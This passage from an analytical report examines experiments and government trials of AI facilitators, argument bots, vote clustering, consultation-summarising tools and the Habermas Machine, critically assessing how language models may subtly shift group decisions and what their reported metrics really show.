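The first study, with 204 participants, compared Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini. Each model had the same one-sentence instruction to help the group explore its options and move towards an exact split. The second study, with 675 participants, used only Gemini and compared two styles of facilitation with no facilitation. A summarising facilitator recapped views and pointed out where they overlapped or conflicted. A questioning facilitator watched for six problems, such as one member staying quiet or the group agreeing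 without giving reasons, and responded mostly with questions. Both had instructions not to introduce ideas of their own.

Parisi and colleagues measured consensus with Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure of agreement:

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the average squared difference between members' figures for the same charity, and $D_e$ is the average squared difference between any two of the group's figures, regardless of charity. The researchers converted alpha to a scale from 0 to 100 by calculating $(300\alpha+100)/4$ and setting negative results to 0. Members of one group opened their discussion with splits of 60/20/20, 45/30/25 and 40/30/30. Those splits give an alpha of 0.67 and a score of about 75, compared with 100 for identical splits.

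The score $D_o$ depends only on how close the members' allocations are to each other, so it wouldn't change if a facilitator persuaded all three members to move five points from one charity to another.

Facilitation had no significant effect on consensus. Average scores rose by 7.1 points without a facilitator, 8.5 with the summarising facilitator and 7.1 with the questioning one. Scores had little room to improve, because the median group without a facilitator already reached 100. The null result is therefore weak evidence about groups that seriously disagree, as people setting rules for AI might well do. Participants still preferred having a facilitator, and the more they cared about the outcome, the less likely they were to prefer having none ($r=-0.32$).

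The facilitators affected where the money went. Participants gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less with the questioning facilitator than without one, and 3.8 points less with the summarising facilitator. Three charities shared each round's budget, so 5.5 points is about a sixth of an average charity's share. Neither facilitator was designed to favour or disfavour any charity.

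### How a recap can shift a decision

Parisi and colleagues suggest that the cause is anchoring, people's tendency to keep their judgements close to a number they have just seen. In the transcripts, facilitators often repeated the splits that participants had proposed, including unusual ones. When an apparently neutral facilitator neatly restated a figure that one person had mentioned in passing, the group could start negotiating around it. The shifts also tended to be larger for charities on which people's allocations varied more, where unusual proposals are more likely.

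One discussion from the first study fits this account. A participant had given 40% to each of two animal charities and 20% to housing for orphans. Another had given everything to the animal charities but was happy to change. Gemini repeated both splits and later asked whether the group would be comfortable with 50/50/0, or whether anyone wanted to argue for giving the orphans a small share. All three participants accepted 50/50/0 within about half a minute. But the first participant had already offered to go to 50/50 shortly after the recap, so the group might have reached that split without help.

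Anchoring alone does not easily explain these results, because the summarising facilitator's main job was recapping, yet the questioning facilitator produced the larger shift. The questioning facilitator most often detected agreement that came too quickly or without reasons, and it usually responded by checking whether everyone really agreed. Asking people whether they are sure could lead them to change a decision even without an anchor. The gap between 5.5 and 3.8 points could also be chance. An experiment could separate these explanations by letting some facilitators repeat participants' figures and forbidding others to.

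A recap can also be wrong. In another discussion from the first study, GPT-5 mini tried to average three people's splits between a rainforest charity, children in remote villages and aid to Sudan. One participant had written "40-40-20" and then explained that the 20 was for the rainforest. The model entered 40 for the rainforest and 20 for Sudan. Its "combined proposal" therefore gave the rainforest 21% and Sudan 45%, instead of the correct 14% and 52%. The chat closed four seconds later, before anyone could object.

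That same facilitator had begun by offering three ready-made splits before any participant had suggested one, and one person replied with just the letter of an option. The instructions in the first study didn't forbid this. The second study's instructions for the summarising facilitator did, but they also included a sample reply that proposed testing "a midpoint or blended approach". That proposal favours compromise over either of the original positions, even though it looks like help with the process.

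The shifts themselves call for some caution. Parisi and colleagues describe the analysis by charity as exploratory, and they did not choose the sample size with it in mind. Nine charities and two facilitators make 18 comparisons, so about one should reach the usual 5% threshold by chance. The result for the women's fund ($p<0.001$) would remain significant after a correction for 18 comparisons. However, that p-value is too low if the test counted the three members of a group as independent, because they usually ended up with nearly the same split.

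It is also hard to know how far the finding extends. The participants had five minutes and a financial reason to agree, so a ready-made number was especially convenient. In a longer discussion, the effect could fade as people think again, or grow as the facilitator repeats itself. The study had no human facilitator for comparison, and people who chair meetings also repeat some proposals and forget others. It does show that an instruction to stay neutral doesn't guarantee a neutral effect.

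### Felt and measured inclusion

Many participants who preferred a facilitator said that it made the discussion more inclusive. This theme appeared 90 times in comments about the summarising facilitator and 106 times in comments about the questioning one. People who preferred no facilitator didn't mention inclusion. The measurements from the second study give a different picture:

| | No facilitator | Summarising | Questioning |
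|---|---|---|---|
| Messages from participants per discussion | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Inequality (variance in messages per member) | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |
| Words from the facilitator | 0 | 186 | 120 |
| "I felt heard and understood" (1 to 5) | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Satisfaction with the outcome (1 to 5) | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

Participation was no more equal with a facilitator, and people wrote slightly less. By its own records, the questioning facilitator invited quieter members to speak 251 times, about once per discussion, with hardly any effect on the balance. Even in ratings given right after each round, people felt no more heard. They expressed a sense of inclusion mainly when explaining their preference at the end.

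Counting messages is a crude way to measure inclusion. A recap may keep a quiet person's idea in the discussion even if she writes nothing more, and Parisi and colleagues didn't measure whose ideas the groups took up. But a facilitator that thanks people by name and repeats their points can also seem inclusive without changing anything. In the first study, participants preferred Gemini and GPT to Haiku, even though Gemini and GPT wrote more than four-fifths of the words in their discussions and the groups with Haiku talked more among themselves.

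Satisfaction ratings can't show that a facilitator is neutral. Participants see only a few discussions and can't know what their group would have decided without the facilitator. The loss to the women's fund is visible only across many groups. Participants were equally satisfied with the outcome in all three conditions, including the two in which the fund received less.

### Introducing missing arguments

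A group can also go wrong by never thinking of an important argument. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi, 2025) tested a remedy called ArgumentBot in two preregistered experiments, with 1,786 and 2,611 people in Britain. Groups of four or five chatted for ten minutes about whether healthcare should use AI.

The researchers had asked 66 experts from politics, universities and civil society for their views on the question. Two of the researchers turned the answers into a list of arguments and wrote a short explanation of each. After two, five and eight minutes, a language model compared the chat with the list and picked one argument that nobody had mentioned. The bot then asked, "Have you considered…?" and added the explanation. It appeared under the name Alex, either as an ordinary participant or as a moderator. In some groups of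 the second experiment, a label identified it as an AI.

Groups with the bot used more of the listed arguments, even when the researchers excluded the bot's own messages. In the first experiment, the average rose from 14.7 to 16.2. In the second, it rose from 15.4 to 17.4 when the bot was labelled a moderator and to 16.6 when it was labelled an AI moderator. The AI label made no significant difference, so organisers can say they are using a bot without losing the benefit.

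These gains are smaller than they may seem. The bot put three arguments into each discussion, and the groups used one or two more than they would have otherwise. Participants repeating some of the bot's suggestions could account for the whole increase. Vuk and colleagues think the bot may also have prompted new ideas, citing a remark about AI spotting rare symptoms that led to a discussion of whether nurses would lose their jobs. The count doesn't distinguish repeated suggestions from new ideas. It also leaves out any argument that wasn't on the list, however original.

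ArgumentBot didn't change how evenly people took part either. In the second experiment, people felt there was less opportunity to contribute when the bot was present, and under three of its four labels they rated the discussion as less representative. These effects were small, at most about a fifth of a standard deviation. Parisi and colleagues' facilitators in the charity experiments also didn't change how evenly people took part, but they were praised for inclusiveness. Facilitators that respond to people's points seem to make them feel included, while a bot that interrupts with points from elsewhere seems to make them feel less included.

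Like the counterarguments from Li and colleagues' reflection chatbot, ArgumentBot's suggestions go beyond strict facilitation. The bot selects what the group will think about next, and an argument only counts as missing if it is on the bot's list. Vuk and colleagues acknowledge that their list contained expert and mainstream ideas but no fringe opinions. If people were discussing chatbots for children and the list left out the case for banning them, the bot would never bring it up. Even random selection from a list with twenty arguments for a proposal and ten against will produce about two supporting arguments for every opposing one.

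The model does a fairly small share of the work, because people wrote the list and the explanations. It judged which arguments had already come up. When Vuk and colleagues checked a similar task, recognising listed arguments in 100 comments, human coders agreed with the model 80% of the time. As instructed, the model also made the "random" choice itself, so a biased model could favour some arguments. Using an ordinary random-number generator for that choice would prevent this.

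Stanford's forums deal with missing arguments more simply, by giving every participant the full list of pros and cons before they discuss a proposal. Anyone who thinks the list is slanted can tell the group or ask the experts about it. People may still forget an argument they read an hour earlier, and a timely reminder could help.

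## Grouping and summarising what people said

Five people in a chat can keep track of what everyone has said, but organisers of a consultation with thousands of contributions have to condense them. They can group participants by how they voted or comments by content, and in either case someone decides which differences between people to ignore.

### Grouping people by their votes

Polis, the website Anthropic's participants used in 2023, groups people by their votes. Sitra, a Finnish innovation lab, used it for a much larger consultation in 2024, in which over 18,000 people took part, according to Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* (2026).

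The calculation starts from a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. A cell contains 1 for "agree", −1 for "disagree" and 0 for "pass". With 200 statements, each person is a point in a space of 200 dimensions, which nobody can draw. Principal components analysis reduces this to a map by finding the weights that spread people out the most:

$$x_i=\sum_j w_j v_{ij}$$

Here $v_{ij}$ is person $i$'s vote on statement $j$, and $w_j$ is that statement's weight. Statements on which everybody votes the same way don't spread people out, so they get little weight. A second set of weights, chosen to capture differences the first set missed, gives the other coordinate. K-means then places $k$ centres on the map, assigns each person to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats the last two steps until nobody changes group.

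None of these steps needs a language model, although Bertelsmann Stiftung calls Polis "AI-powered". Anyone with the votes and the settings can repeat the calculation and get the same groups.

Choosing the settings still takes judgement. Most of the table is usually empty, because few people vote on everything. In the consultation for Anthropic's chatbot, participants cast an average of about 38 votes each, and 275 statements survived moderation. If the software fills the gaps with each statement's average vote and doesn't correct for the effect, people who cast few votes end up near the middle of the map, whatever they think.

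Near-duplicate statements also distort the map. If ten versions of "AI should protect my privacy" stay on the list, privacy counts about ten times in the calculation and may become what mainly separates the groups. Removing duplicates fixes this, but somebody has to decide whether "AI should not store my data" and "AI should not sell my data" count as duplicates.

Someone must also choose $k$, the number of groups. A common method is to try several values and keep the one with the highest average silhouette score. For each person, the score compares $a$, the average distance to members of their own group, with $b$, the average distance to members of the nearest other group:

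$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

A score near 1 means the person clearly belongs to their group, and a score near 0 means they are on the border between groups. When two groups and three groups score almost equally well, a few late votes can decide which number the software picks.

The groups have no names at first, so a person or a language model has to describe them. Whether a group is called "cautious" or "anti-technology" affects how everyone else reads its votes.

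### How merging two groups changes the result

Suppose 100 people vote on a statement, and a statement needs majority support in every group to pass. The software finds three groups:

| Group | Members | Approve | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55 | 44 | 80% |
| B | 30 | 21 | 70% |
| C | 15 | 3 | 20% |
| B and C merged | 45 | 24 | 53% |

With three groups, the statement fails because of group C. If the software forms two groups instead, by merging B with C, 24 of the merged group's 45 members approve and the statement passes, although nobody has changed their vote. The score Huang and colleagues used to select principles, the product of the groups' approval rates, would rise from 0.11 to 0.43.

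The result also depends on which groups merge. If C joins A, the statement passes with 67% approval in the larger group. If A and B merge, C remains separate and still blocks it. A group that voted like C but was merged with B would need at least 20 members to block the statement.

Increasing the number of groups therefore moves the rule from majority toward unanimity. With one group, the statement needs only a simple majority, so it passes with the approval of 68 of 100 people. If every person were a separate group, a single "no" would block it.

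There is no correct number of groups, $k$. Suppose the statement is "A chatbot may remember what a user has told it", and many people in C have had a violent partner who read their messages. Most people would want to hear that objection before the statement passed. If people in C instead dislike chatbots for reasons unrelated to one another, giving 15 of them a veto is harder to justify. The votes are the same in both cases, so someone has to read what people wrote to tell them apart. Organisers can at least fix the rule for choosing $k$ before they see any votes, and publish which statements would have passed with one group more or fewer.

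### Grouping comments by their text

A language model can sort written comments without any votes. The UK Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) describes a tool that does this with Google's Gemini models. The models go through the responses several times in different random orders, producing a list of themes each time. The tool then merges similar themes, and civil servants read a random sample of responses and correct the list. Finally, the models check every response against every theme, and the tool records a theme for a response if most of the models find it there.

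Grouping comments involves choosing how finely to divide themes, a choice that doesn't arise with a table of votes. Some of the department's reviewers couldn't decide whether to keep one theme for accessible travel or have a separate one for each mode of transport. Suppose a consultation about AI receives 40 comments in favour of clearer privacy settings, 30 in favour of banning companion chatbots for children, and 25 in favour of allowing them with a parent's consent. Privacy is the most common theme. If the model merges the last two themes into "protecting children", the merged theme becomes the most common, with 55 comments, but it no longer shows whether people want a ban, which the developer needs to know.

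The strongest argument for these tools is that they process every response. Human analysts usually build their list of themes from a sample, and the department's guidance recommends 100 to 200 responses. If one person in a hundred raises a point, a random sample of 150 has a 22% chance ($0.99^{150}$) of missing it. The department's tool also keeps a separate list of rare themes that may matter for policy. However, the civil servants who correct its lists read only a sample of the responses to a large consultation, so they could easily overlook a rare theme that the tool had missed.

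### Error rates in government tools

The Department for Transport tested its tool in two ways. In a blind test, people and the tool analysed the same responses independently. In live consultations, reviewers started from the tool's output and changed what they disagreed with.

| | Blind test | Live use |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people's themes that the tool found | 75% | 90% |
| Share of the tool's themes that people also had | 50% | 91% |
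| Accuracy in assigning themes to responses (F₁) | 0.75 | 0.93 |

F₁ combines precision $P$, the share of the tool's themes that are right, and recall $R$, the share of the right themes that the tool found:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If the tool assigns themes A and B to a response and a person assigns A, B and C, precision is 1, recall is two thirds and F₁ is 0.8.

Some of the improvement in live use may be real, because the questions were different and the department had upgraded the models. But the department acknowledges that what the tool showed its live reviewers may have anchored them. The blind test is a better guide to how far the tool and an independent analyst would differ. In that test, the tool found 124 of the analysts' 165 themes, and only 57% on the worst question. Half of the tool's themes had no match in the human lists. These could be good themes that the analysts missed,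 minor ones they left out, or inventions, and the department did not check which.

Even the blind F₁ of 0.75 overstates the tool's performance, because the tool was given the human analysts' themes before it assigned them. The department cites a 2024 study by Francis and colleagues in which models both generated the themes and assigned them. The best F₁ in that study was 0.45, since a model can't assign a theme that is missing from its list.

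Consult, another government tool, had a much larger test on a consultation about disability benefits and employment support. Incubator for AI, the government team that built the tool, reports in *Consult Evaluation* (2025) that 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses. Reviewers left the tool's themes unchanged for 73% of responses, and the average F₁ was 0.816. Two people reviewing the same response gave identical themes only 65% of the time, with an F₁ of 0.710. The team concludes that the tool is at least as good as a human process.

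That conclusion doesn't follow, because both reviewers started from the tool's answer. Two people who separately edit the same list will usually end up further from each other than either is from the original. If each reviewer leaves 73% of the answers unchanged and their edits are unrelated, both will leave the same answer unchanged only 53% of the time ($0.73^2$). The tool could therefore score higher without being better than a person working alone. Policy experts also gave more feedback on the themes between the two comparisons, so the later reviewers may have had a clearer list.

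The review gives some idea of what the tool misses. Reviewers added almost three times as many themes as they removed. They marked 4.5% of responses "none of the above", meaning a real answer fitted no theme on the list. Incubator for AI takes this low figure as a sign that the list was complete enough, which is reasonable if the aim is to find common themes. But 4.5% is about 3,200 responses, and in a consultation on rules for AI, they would be among the first worth reading.

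The models' confidence does not help find errors. The Department for Transport found that it was close to 100% for every assignment tested, including those reviewers rejected. The tool also gives users a confidence interval for how common each theme is, calculated by repeatedly resampling the responses after the models have labelled them. This shows how much the figure might vary with a different set of respondents. If the models consistently mislabel one kind of comment, the interval will be just as narrow but centred on the wrong figure.

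Both teams checked for bias against particular groups. Consult did equally well for people with and without a disability. The transport tool showed no consistent differences by age, education, ethnicity or several other characteristics, although its sample included very few people over 70 or without qualifications. For a value-setting process, it would be more useful to know whether a tool misclassifies comments from critics of AI more often than comments from supporters. An organiser could test this by having people sort a few hundred comments from each side without seeing the tool's answers.

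### Time savings in Cambridge

The OECD chapter on AI in public participation describes how, in 2024, Cambridge's city council used a tool from the company Go Vocal to analyse residents' comments on design guidelines for the city's northern neighbourhoods. The council's consultation team estimated that this saved about half the time needed to analyse written contributions.

Other accounts don't mention that the saving was an estimate. Bertelsmann Stiftung writes that the tool cut the time by about half. The title of Digital Planning Directory's *Cambridge City Council analyses input 50% faster with Go Vocal's AI assistant* changes the claim slightly, because working 50% faster saves only a third of the time. Go Vocal advertises analysis "up to 50% faster". A saving of about half is believable, but it is the users' own impression, and the OECD gives no error rate alongside it.

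In a separate project in the same area, Greater Cambridge Shared Planning, the planning authority for the city and the surrounding district, worked with the University of Liverpool on a tool called PlanAI. The authority's *The use of Artificial Intelligence in Planning* reports that officers took 18.5 hours to summarise comments on three draft planning documents, while the tool took 16 minutes. According to the University of Liverpool's *The government wants local authorities to embrace AI* (2025), an officer needed just over 60 hours to download and process the 320 submissions, including summarising them. Using the tool for the summaries would therefore cut the total by about 30%, not counting the time needed to check its output.

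Later trials also needed time for preparation. In *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026), the UK housing ministry (MHCLG) reports efficiency gains of around 90% across five more planning authorities, but for some of them, removing personal details, formatting the data and rerunning the tool took two to three weeks. Staff in Greenwich found that the tool had matched some comments to the wrong policies.

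Greater Cambridge Shared Planning also published five pairs of summaries, which show quality better than the timings do. Most pairs broadly agree, and the tool's versions often keep details that the officer dropped. In one pair, the two summaries have almost nothing in common. In the officer's version, the respondent complains that the plan says far too little about improving the existing hospital and accuses the planners of pasting in national policy. The tool's version lists five corrections to other paragraphs and ends with a request for a "more nuanced and evidence-based approach". The original comment isn't printed beside them, so a reader can't tell whether the tool missed the main complaint, the officer missed five smaller ones, or somebody paired the wrong texts.

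MHCLG describes the tool's output as an impartial account that gives no weight to any view. But any summary gives some points more space than others, and early thematic reports from the trials did not distinguish issues that many people had raised from issues that only a few had raised.

In Greater Cambridge, people could opt out of having AI summarise their comments. About 5% did so in the most recent consultation, and officers analysed their comments by hand. The same option would suit a consultation about AI, but the people who used it would probably be more wary of AI than average. Any difference between how officers and the tool summarise comments would then affect one side of the debate more than the other.

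### Whose views summaries leave out

Planning officers can compare a summary of one comment with the original, but a summary of hundreds of opinions is harder to check. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) introduces DeliberationBank, a dataset for checking such summaries. The researchers collected 3,000 written opinions from Americans, 300 on each of ten questions about technology, social media and public policy. Five models then wrote 750 summaries of these opinions.

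Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion and rated one summary from 1 to 5 on how well it represented that opinion, how informative and neutral it was, and how suitable it was for policymakers. Their opinions weren't among those summarised, so a low rating could also mean that nobody in the original sample had shared their view.

Comparing 18 models required far more ratings than people could provide, so the researchers trained a small language model to predict them. Its predictions had a moderate correlation with human ratings, about 0.48, compared with about 0.20 for the best general-purpose model. The trained model gave the 18 models average scores from 0.55 to 0.62, which correspond to roughly 3.4 and 4.0 on the original five-point scale. Summaries improved as the models received more opinions, but only up to about 100.

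The researchers then collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes people's lives. They asked participants whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans. The summaries were worse at representing people who said yes than at representing everyone else. The gap reached 0.08 on tariffs, about as large as the difference between the best and worst models' overall scores, but was only about 0.02 on AI.

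People can be wrong about whether they are in a minority, so the researchers also used software to find the most unusual opinions. These scored about 0.03 lower than the others on tariffs and 0.04 lower on AI. The two methods picked out mostly different people. Those who felt they were in a minority often wrote hesitantly but said fairly common things, while the software picked out responses like one from somebody who used AI to help brew kombucha. A summary can leave out kombucha without doing harm, but leaving out hesitant people could do some, particularly if a writing assistant has already made others sound more confident, as it did in the experiments by Röttger and colleagues.

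When the researchers picked people at random instead, the gap almost vanished, so the size of the groups doesn't explain it. The judging model still might, because it learned from ordinary people's ratings and may give unusual or unclear opinions low scores even when the summary covers them. Human ratings from the people who felt they were in a minority would settle this. The benchmark also contains only summaries written by models, so it can't show whether a tired official reading 1,000 comments would treat minorities any better.

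### When a summary becomes a draft

When only officials see a summary, it serves as a guide to the comments, and anyone who doubts it can check them. Once participants see the summary too, they start to work from it. Facilitators' recaps in live discussions may already have this effect, and a written summary lasts longer and covers more.

Suppose 40 people discuss what a chatbot should do if a user seems suicidal. Twenty-two want it to alert someone, ten want it to do so only if the user agrees, and eight want it never to do so. A model summarises: "Participants felt that chatbots should alert someone when a user is at risk, while respecting privacy." Nobody proposed this rule, which combines the largest group's position with a phrase that sounds like a concession to the others but doesn't specify what the chatbot should do when a user refuses. If the organiser asks for comments on the sentence,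 people will probably discuss how to define "at risk". The eight who opposed any alert would have to reopen a question that the summary presents as settled.

DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies, objects to this practice on somewhat different grounds. In *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026) criticise handing transcripts to a model and presenting its summary to the group as "what you said". Practitioners describe the result as a "layer of plastic wrap" between people and their own work. In the view of Chwalisz and colleagues, a group comes to feel that it owns the outcome by making sense of the discussion together, so even an accurate summary could do harm if it replaced that work.

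They also suggest an answer to their own complaint: a model could write a summary that is openly a draft, which a facilitator would check and the group would then revise together. This gives people a shared starting point, which matters when 40 tired participants would otherwise begin from a blank page or several hours of transcript.

How much this helps depends on how thoroughly people revise, and the evidence on that is discouraging. Röttger and colleagues' participants seldom edited what a model had written about their own opinions, and people may have even less reason to edit a summary of everybody's opinions, which belongs to no one in particular. The transport department's reviewers agreed with its tool more when they started from the tool's themes, even though they had training and a procedure to follow. People are also better at correcting what a summary says than at noticing what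 it leaves out.

Small groups can reduce this problem by writing down their own main points before they see the model's version, which makes a missing point easy to spot. Organisers can also link every sentence of the summary to the comments behind it, and ask each participant how well the summary represents their opinion, as DeliberationBank's raters were asked. If the low ratings came mostly from the eight people who opposed any alert, the organisers would know what to fix.

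The model's wording can still end up in the result. If people later vote on a revised version of its summary, the model has written the first draft of a candidate statement, even if the organiser's plan lists the step as summarising.

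## Drafting the text people vote on

A model that drafts the text can influence the result, even though participants can vote the draft down. Rejecting a draft usually leaves the old rule in place, so people who dislike that rule will accept a draft that is some way from what they want.

### Why a vote doesn't remove the drafter's influence

Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal published the standard model of this problem in 1978, with local votes on school budgets in mind. Officials propose a budget, voters can only accept or reject it, and a fallback budget applies if they reject it.

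Suppose five people are deciding how often a chatbot should remind users that it isn't human, on a scale from 0 (never) to 10 (in every reply). The existing rule is 0. Their ideal settings are 1, 3, 4, 6 and 9, so the median voter wants 4, and each person prefers whichever option is closer to their ideal. The drafter wants 7 and offers it as the only alternative to the existing rule.

The median voter is 3 points away from the draft and 4 points away from the existing rule, and so votes yes. The people at 6 and 9 do the same, and the draft passes by three votes to two. If $q$ is the existing rule and $m$ is the median voter's ideal, the median voter accepts any draft $x$ for which

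$$|x-m|\le|q-m|$$

Here that means anything from 0 to 8. If participants could propose amendments, someone would suggest 5 instead of 7, and then 4 instead of 5. A majority would support each change, and no further amendment could beat 4.

The drafter's advantage depends on how bad the fallback is. If the existing rule were 3, the median voter would accept only drafts between 3 and 5. On many questions about AI, there is no written rule, or the developer will decide alone if the vote fails. People who find either outcome worse than a mediocre draft will approve the draft. An organiser can reduce the drafter's advantage by offering a better fallback, such as another round of drafting.

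This can apply even to a language model with no goals of its own, because a consistent slant in its wording could put its drafts at 7 just as a deliberate plan would. The model may also have read everybody's opinion before it writes, and so know more about the voters than most human drafters do. But a model trained to write drafts that people like, and not merely ones that pass, should produce drafts closer to 4.

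Open amendment has limits too. Once a text covers two or more issues, there may be no version that beats all the others, so amendments can keep returning to earlier versions until someone decides to stop. Open amendment is also slow, especially with a thousand participants.

### How the Habermas Machine drafts

In the main experiment on drafting by a model, Google DeepMind researchers tested the Habermas Machine with 5,734 people in the UK. They named it after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they could deliberate under ideal conditions. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes how a typical group of five used it.

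Each participant had five minutes to write a private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The machine generated many "group statements", and a second model chose which to show by predicting how each participant would rank them. Participants ranked the statements they saw and wrote private critiques of the winner. The machine then produced revised statements from the opinions and critiques, and participants ranked those. Finally, they chose between the original winner and the winning revision. The whole process took about 15 minutes per question.

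This gave participants much more control than a single yes-or-no vote, but the machine still wrote every version, and they could only ask for changes. A participant who thought of a better sentence could not propose it to the group or find out whether anyone else had made the same complaint.

The critiques had an effect. In three sets of groups, totaling 1,692 people, participants preferred the revised statement 64% to 68% of the time. They might have preferred it just because it came later and they had put more work into it. To check this, Tessler and colleagues had another 245 people write critiques, then showed them some revisions that used the critiques and some that ignored them. Participants ranked the revisions that used their critiques higher.

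### Comparison with human mediators

To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each as the mediator. Mediators received training, and they earned a bonus each time the group liked their statement best. The group then compared the mediator's statement with the machine's, without a round of critiques. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time.

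This is a modest lead over amateur mediators, who each wrote only one statement, while the machine wrote many and submitted the one it predicted would do best. A follow-up paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), attributes most of the high endorsement to that selection rather than to the drafting model. A human mediator who could write a dozen versions and test them might also do better.

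The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words against the human mediators' 105, and people tended to rate longer statements more highly. The machine's lead in endorsement remained after the researchers adjusted for length. The machine took seconds, while the human mediators took several minutes.

Another 155 people, who hadn't taken part in the discussions, rated the statements. They found the machine's statements clearer, more informative, better at capturing the majority view and less likely to express the writer's own opinion. Tessler and colleagues summarise this as higher perceived fairness. But the ratings didn't differ significantly on whether a statement summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority view, the qualities that matter most when the statement becomes a rule.

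### How the drafts changed people's views

Participants rated their agreement with a position on each question before and after the session. The researchers calculated group agreement as the gap between the share who agreed and the share who disagreed, so a five-person group split four to one scores 60 points and one split three to two scores 20. The score rose by about eight points on average, equivalent to one person changing sides in every fifth discussion. In the first set of groups, the share that ended up unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

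In another 75 groups, participants rated each other's opinions without a mediator and group agreement did not change, so seeing other people's opinions wasn't enough to cause the convergence. An exploratory analysis found similar convergence when a human mediator's statement beat the machine's. A good statement of common ground may therefore have this effect whoever writes it.

These results matter for the Romer and Rosenthal model because it assumes that voters' preferences stay fixed. If working on the drafts moves the median voter from 4 to 5, the range of drafts that can pass grows from 0–8 to 0–10. A drafter who shifts opinion while asking for approval therefore has more influence than the model predicts, and the final vote will look like ordinary consent.

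After two thirds of the discussions, participants said that the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own original opinion did. This may reflect learning, or the preference for a model's wording that Röttger and colleagues found.

Tessler and colleagues also ran an online citizens' assembly in spring 2023, with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. All the groups discussed the same nine questions, which made it possible to see whether opinion moved in the same direction everywhere. There was some evidence of this on five questions:

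| Position | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

Opinion on Brexit didn't move. Four of the five positions that gained support are more common on the British left. A liberal leaning in the model could explain this, but so could people finding those arguments better. Everyone in the assembly used the machine, so there is no comparison group that could distinguish the two explanations.

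The researchers tested for bias by checking whether groups that received more statements on the "agree" side of their own median opinion also moved more towards agreement. The relationship was not significant, but the estimate was positive (0.11, with a standard error of 0.07), and the 95% confidence interval of about −0.03 to 0.25 does not rule out a modest effect. Because the test compares groups with one another, it also could not detect a bias if all the machine's statements leaned the same way by the same amount.

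### How much weight the minority received

A statement that pleases four people out of five can ignore the fifth. To check for this, Tessler and colleagues used software that turns a text into a list of numbers, and then placed each opinion and statement on a line from "disagree" to "agree". They modelled the position of the group statement, $g$, as a weighted average of the majority's position $M$ and the minority's position $n$:

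$$g=(1-w)M+wn$$

The minority made up 29% of a group on average, and its weight $w$ was also 0.29 in the first statements but rose to 0.36 in the revised ones. On a scale where the majority is at +1 and the minority at −1, this moves the statement from 0.42 to 0.28. This is probably because the first version appealed mostly to the majority, so the minority wrote the critiques that changed it.

This is good evidence that the machine didn't just side with the majority. But the measure is rough, since a participant's place on the line explained only 41% of the variation in how strongly they said they agreed. It also can't distinguish a statement that includes the minority's reasons from one that falls in the middle only because it is vague. For example, "Chatbots should sometimes remind users that they aren't human" would score as a fair compromise between 1 and 9, though a developer would learn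 very little from it.

People still moved towards the majority more often than away from it. When a group disagreed at the start, the majority grew in 29% to 32% of discussions and the minority grew in 20% to 26%. A minority can therefore gain influence over the wording while losing members.

Giving dissent extra weight could also encourage people to exaggerate their objections. In the follow-up, Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the machine relies on people being sincere, and that some may learn to manipulate it after using it repeatedly. Participants in the experiments had little to gain from manipulating it, but a company or campaign group that cared about a rule for AI would have more to gain.

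### Old models and larger groups

Both parts of the machine were versions of Chinchilla, a language model from 2022, further trained on participants' ratings and rankings. Tessler and colleagues call it small and dated, but it predicted participants' rankings better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger model from 2024 with no special training for the task. Newer models would probably write better statements and might also move opinions further. The 2024 results are therefore a poor guide to the size of either effect today.

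The follow-up mainly discusses how to use the method with more people. The 2024 groups had at most five participants, and by 2025 leading models could take in about a thousand times as much text at once as in 2022. Tessler and colleagues warn that a statement meant to satisfy a thousand people could be short and bland, and that nobody could easily check whether the model had invented some of the opinions behind it. The follow-up contains no new experiment with the method, but it cites an early success with a similar tool, which drafts fact-checking notes for the social network X.

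They suggest working in layers. A thousand residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and the machine would draft a statement for each table, then one for every ten tables, and a final one from those ten statements. Participants could inspect all 111 statements, which makes the process easier to check than one enormous summary. But the model would be drafting from its own drafts. If every layer moved the text half a point in the same direction on the 0–10 scale and nobody corrected it, the final statement would be off by 1.5 points.

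### Trust in a machine's draft

*AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes*, a letter to *Science* by the political philosophers Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg (2025), argues that people may endorse the machine's statements because they think it is objective, and that this trust may come from misunderstanding how the system works. Its designers had to choose how to combine rankings and what to train the model for. They could, for example, have favoured the statement that the most dissatisfied member disliked least. A participant who sees the output as neutral may not realise that the designers made such choices.

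Tessler and colleagues don't answer the letter in their follow-up. They are more worried about the opposite problem, algorithm aversion, in which people distrust a computer's output even when it is better than a person's. Their remedies include explaining how the machine works, stressing that it follows democratic principles, and letting participants see and correct its predictions of their preferences. Letting participants correct predictions would also help with Cohen and Kugelberg's worry, but stressing democratic principles could make it worse.

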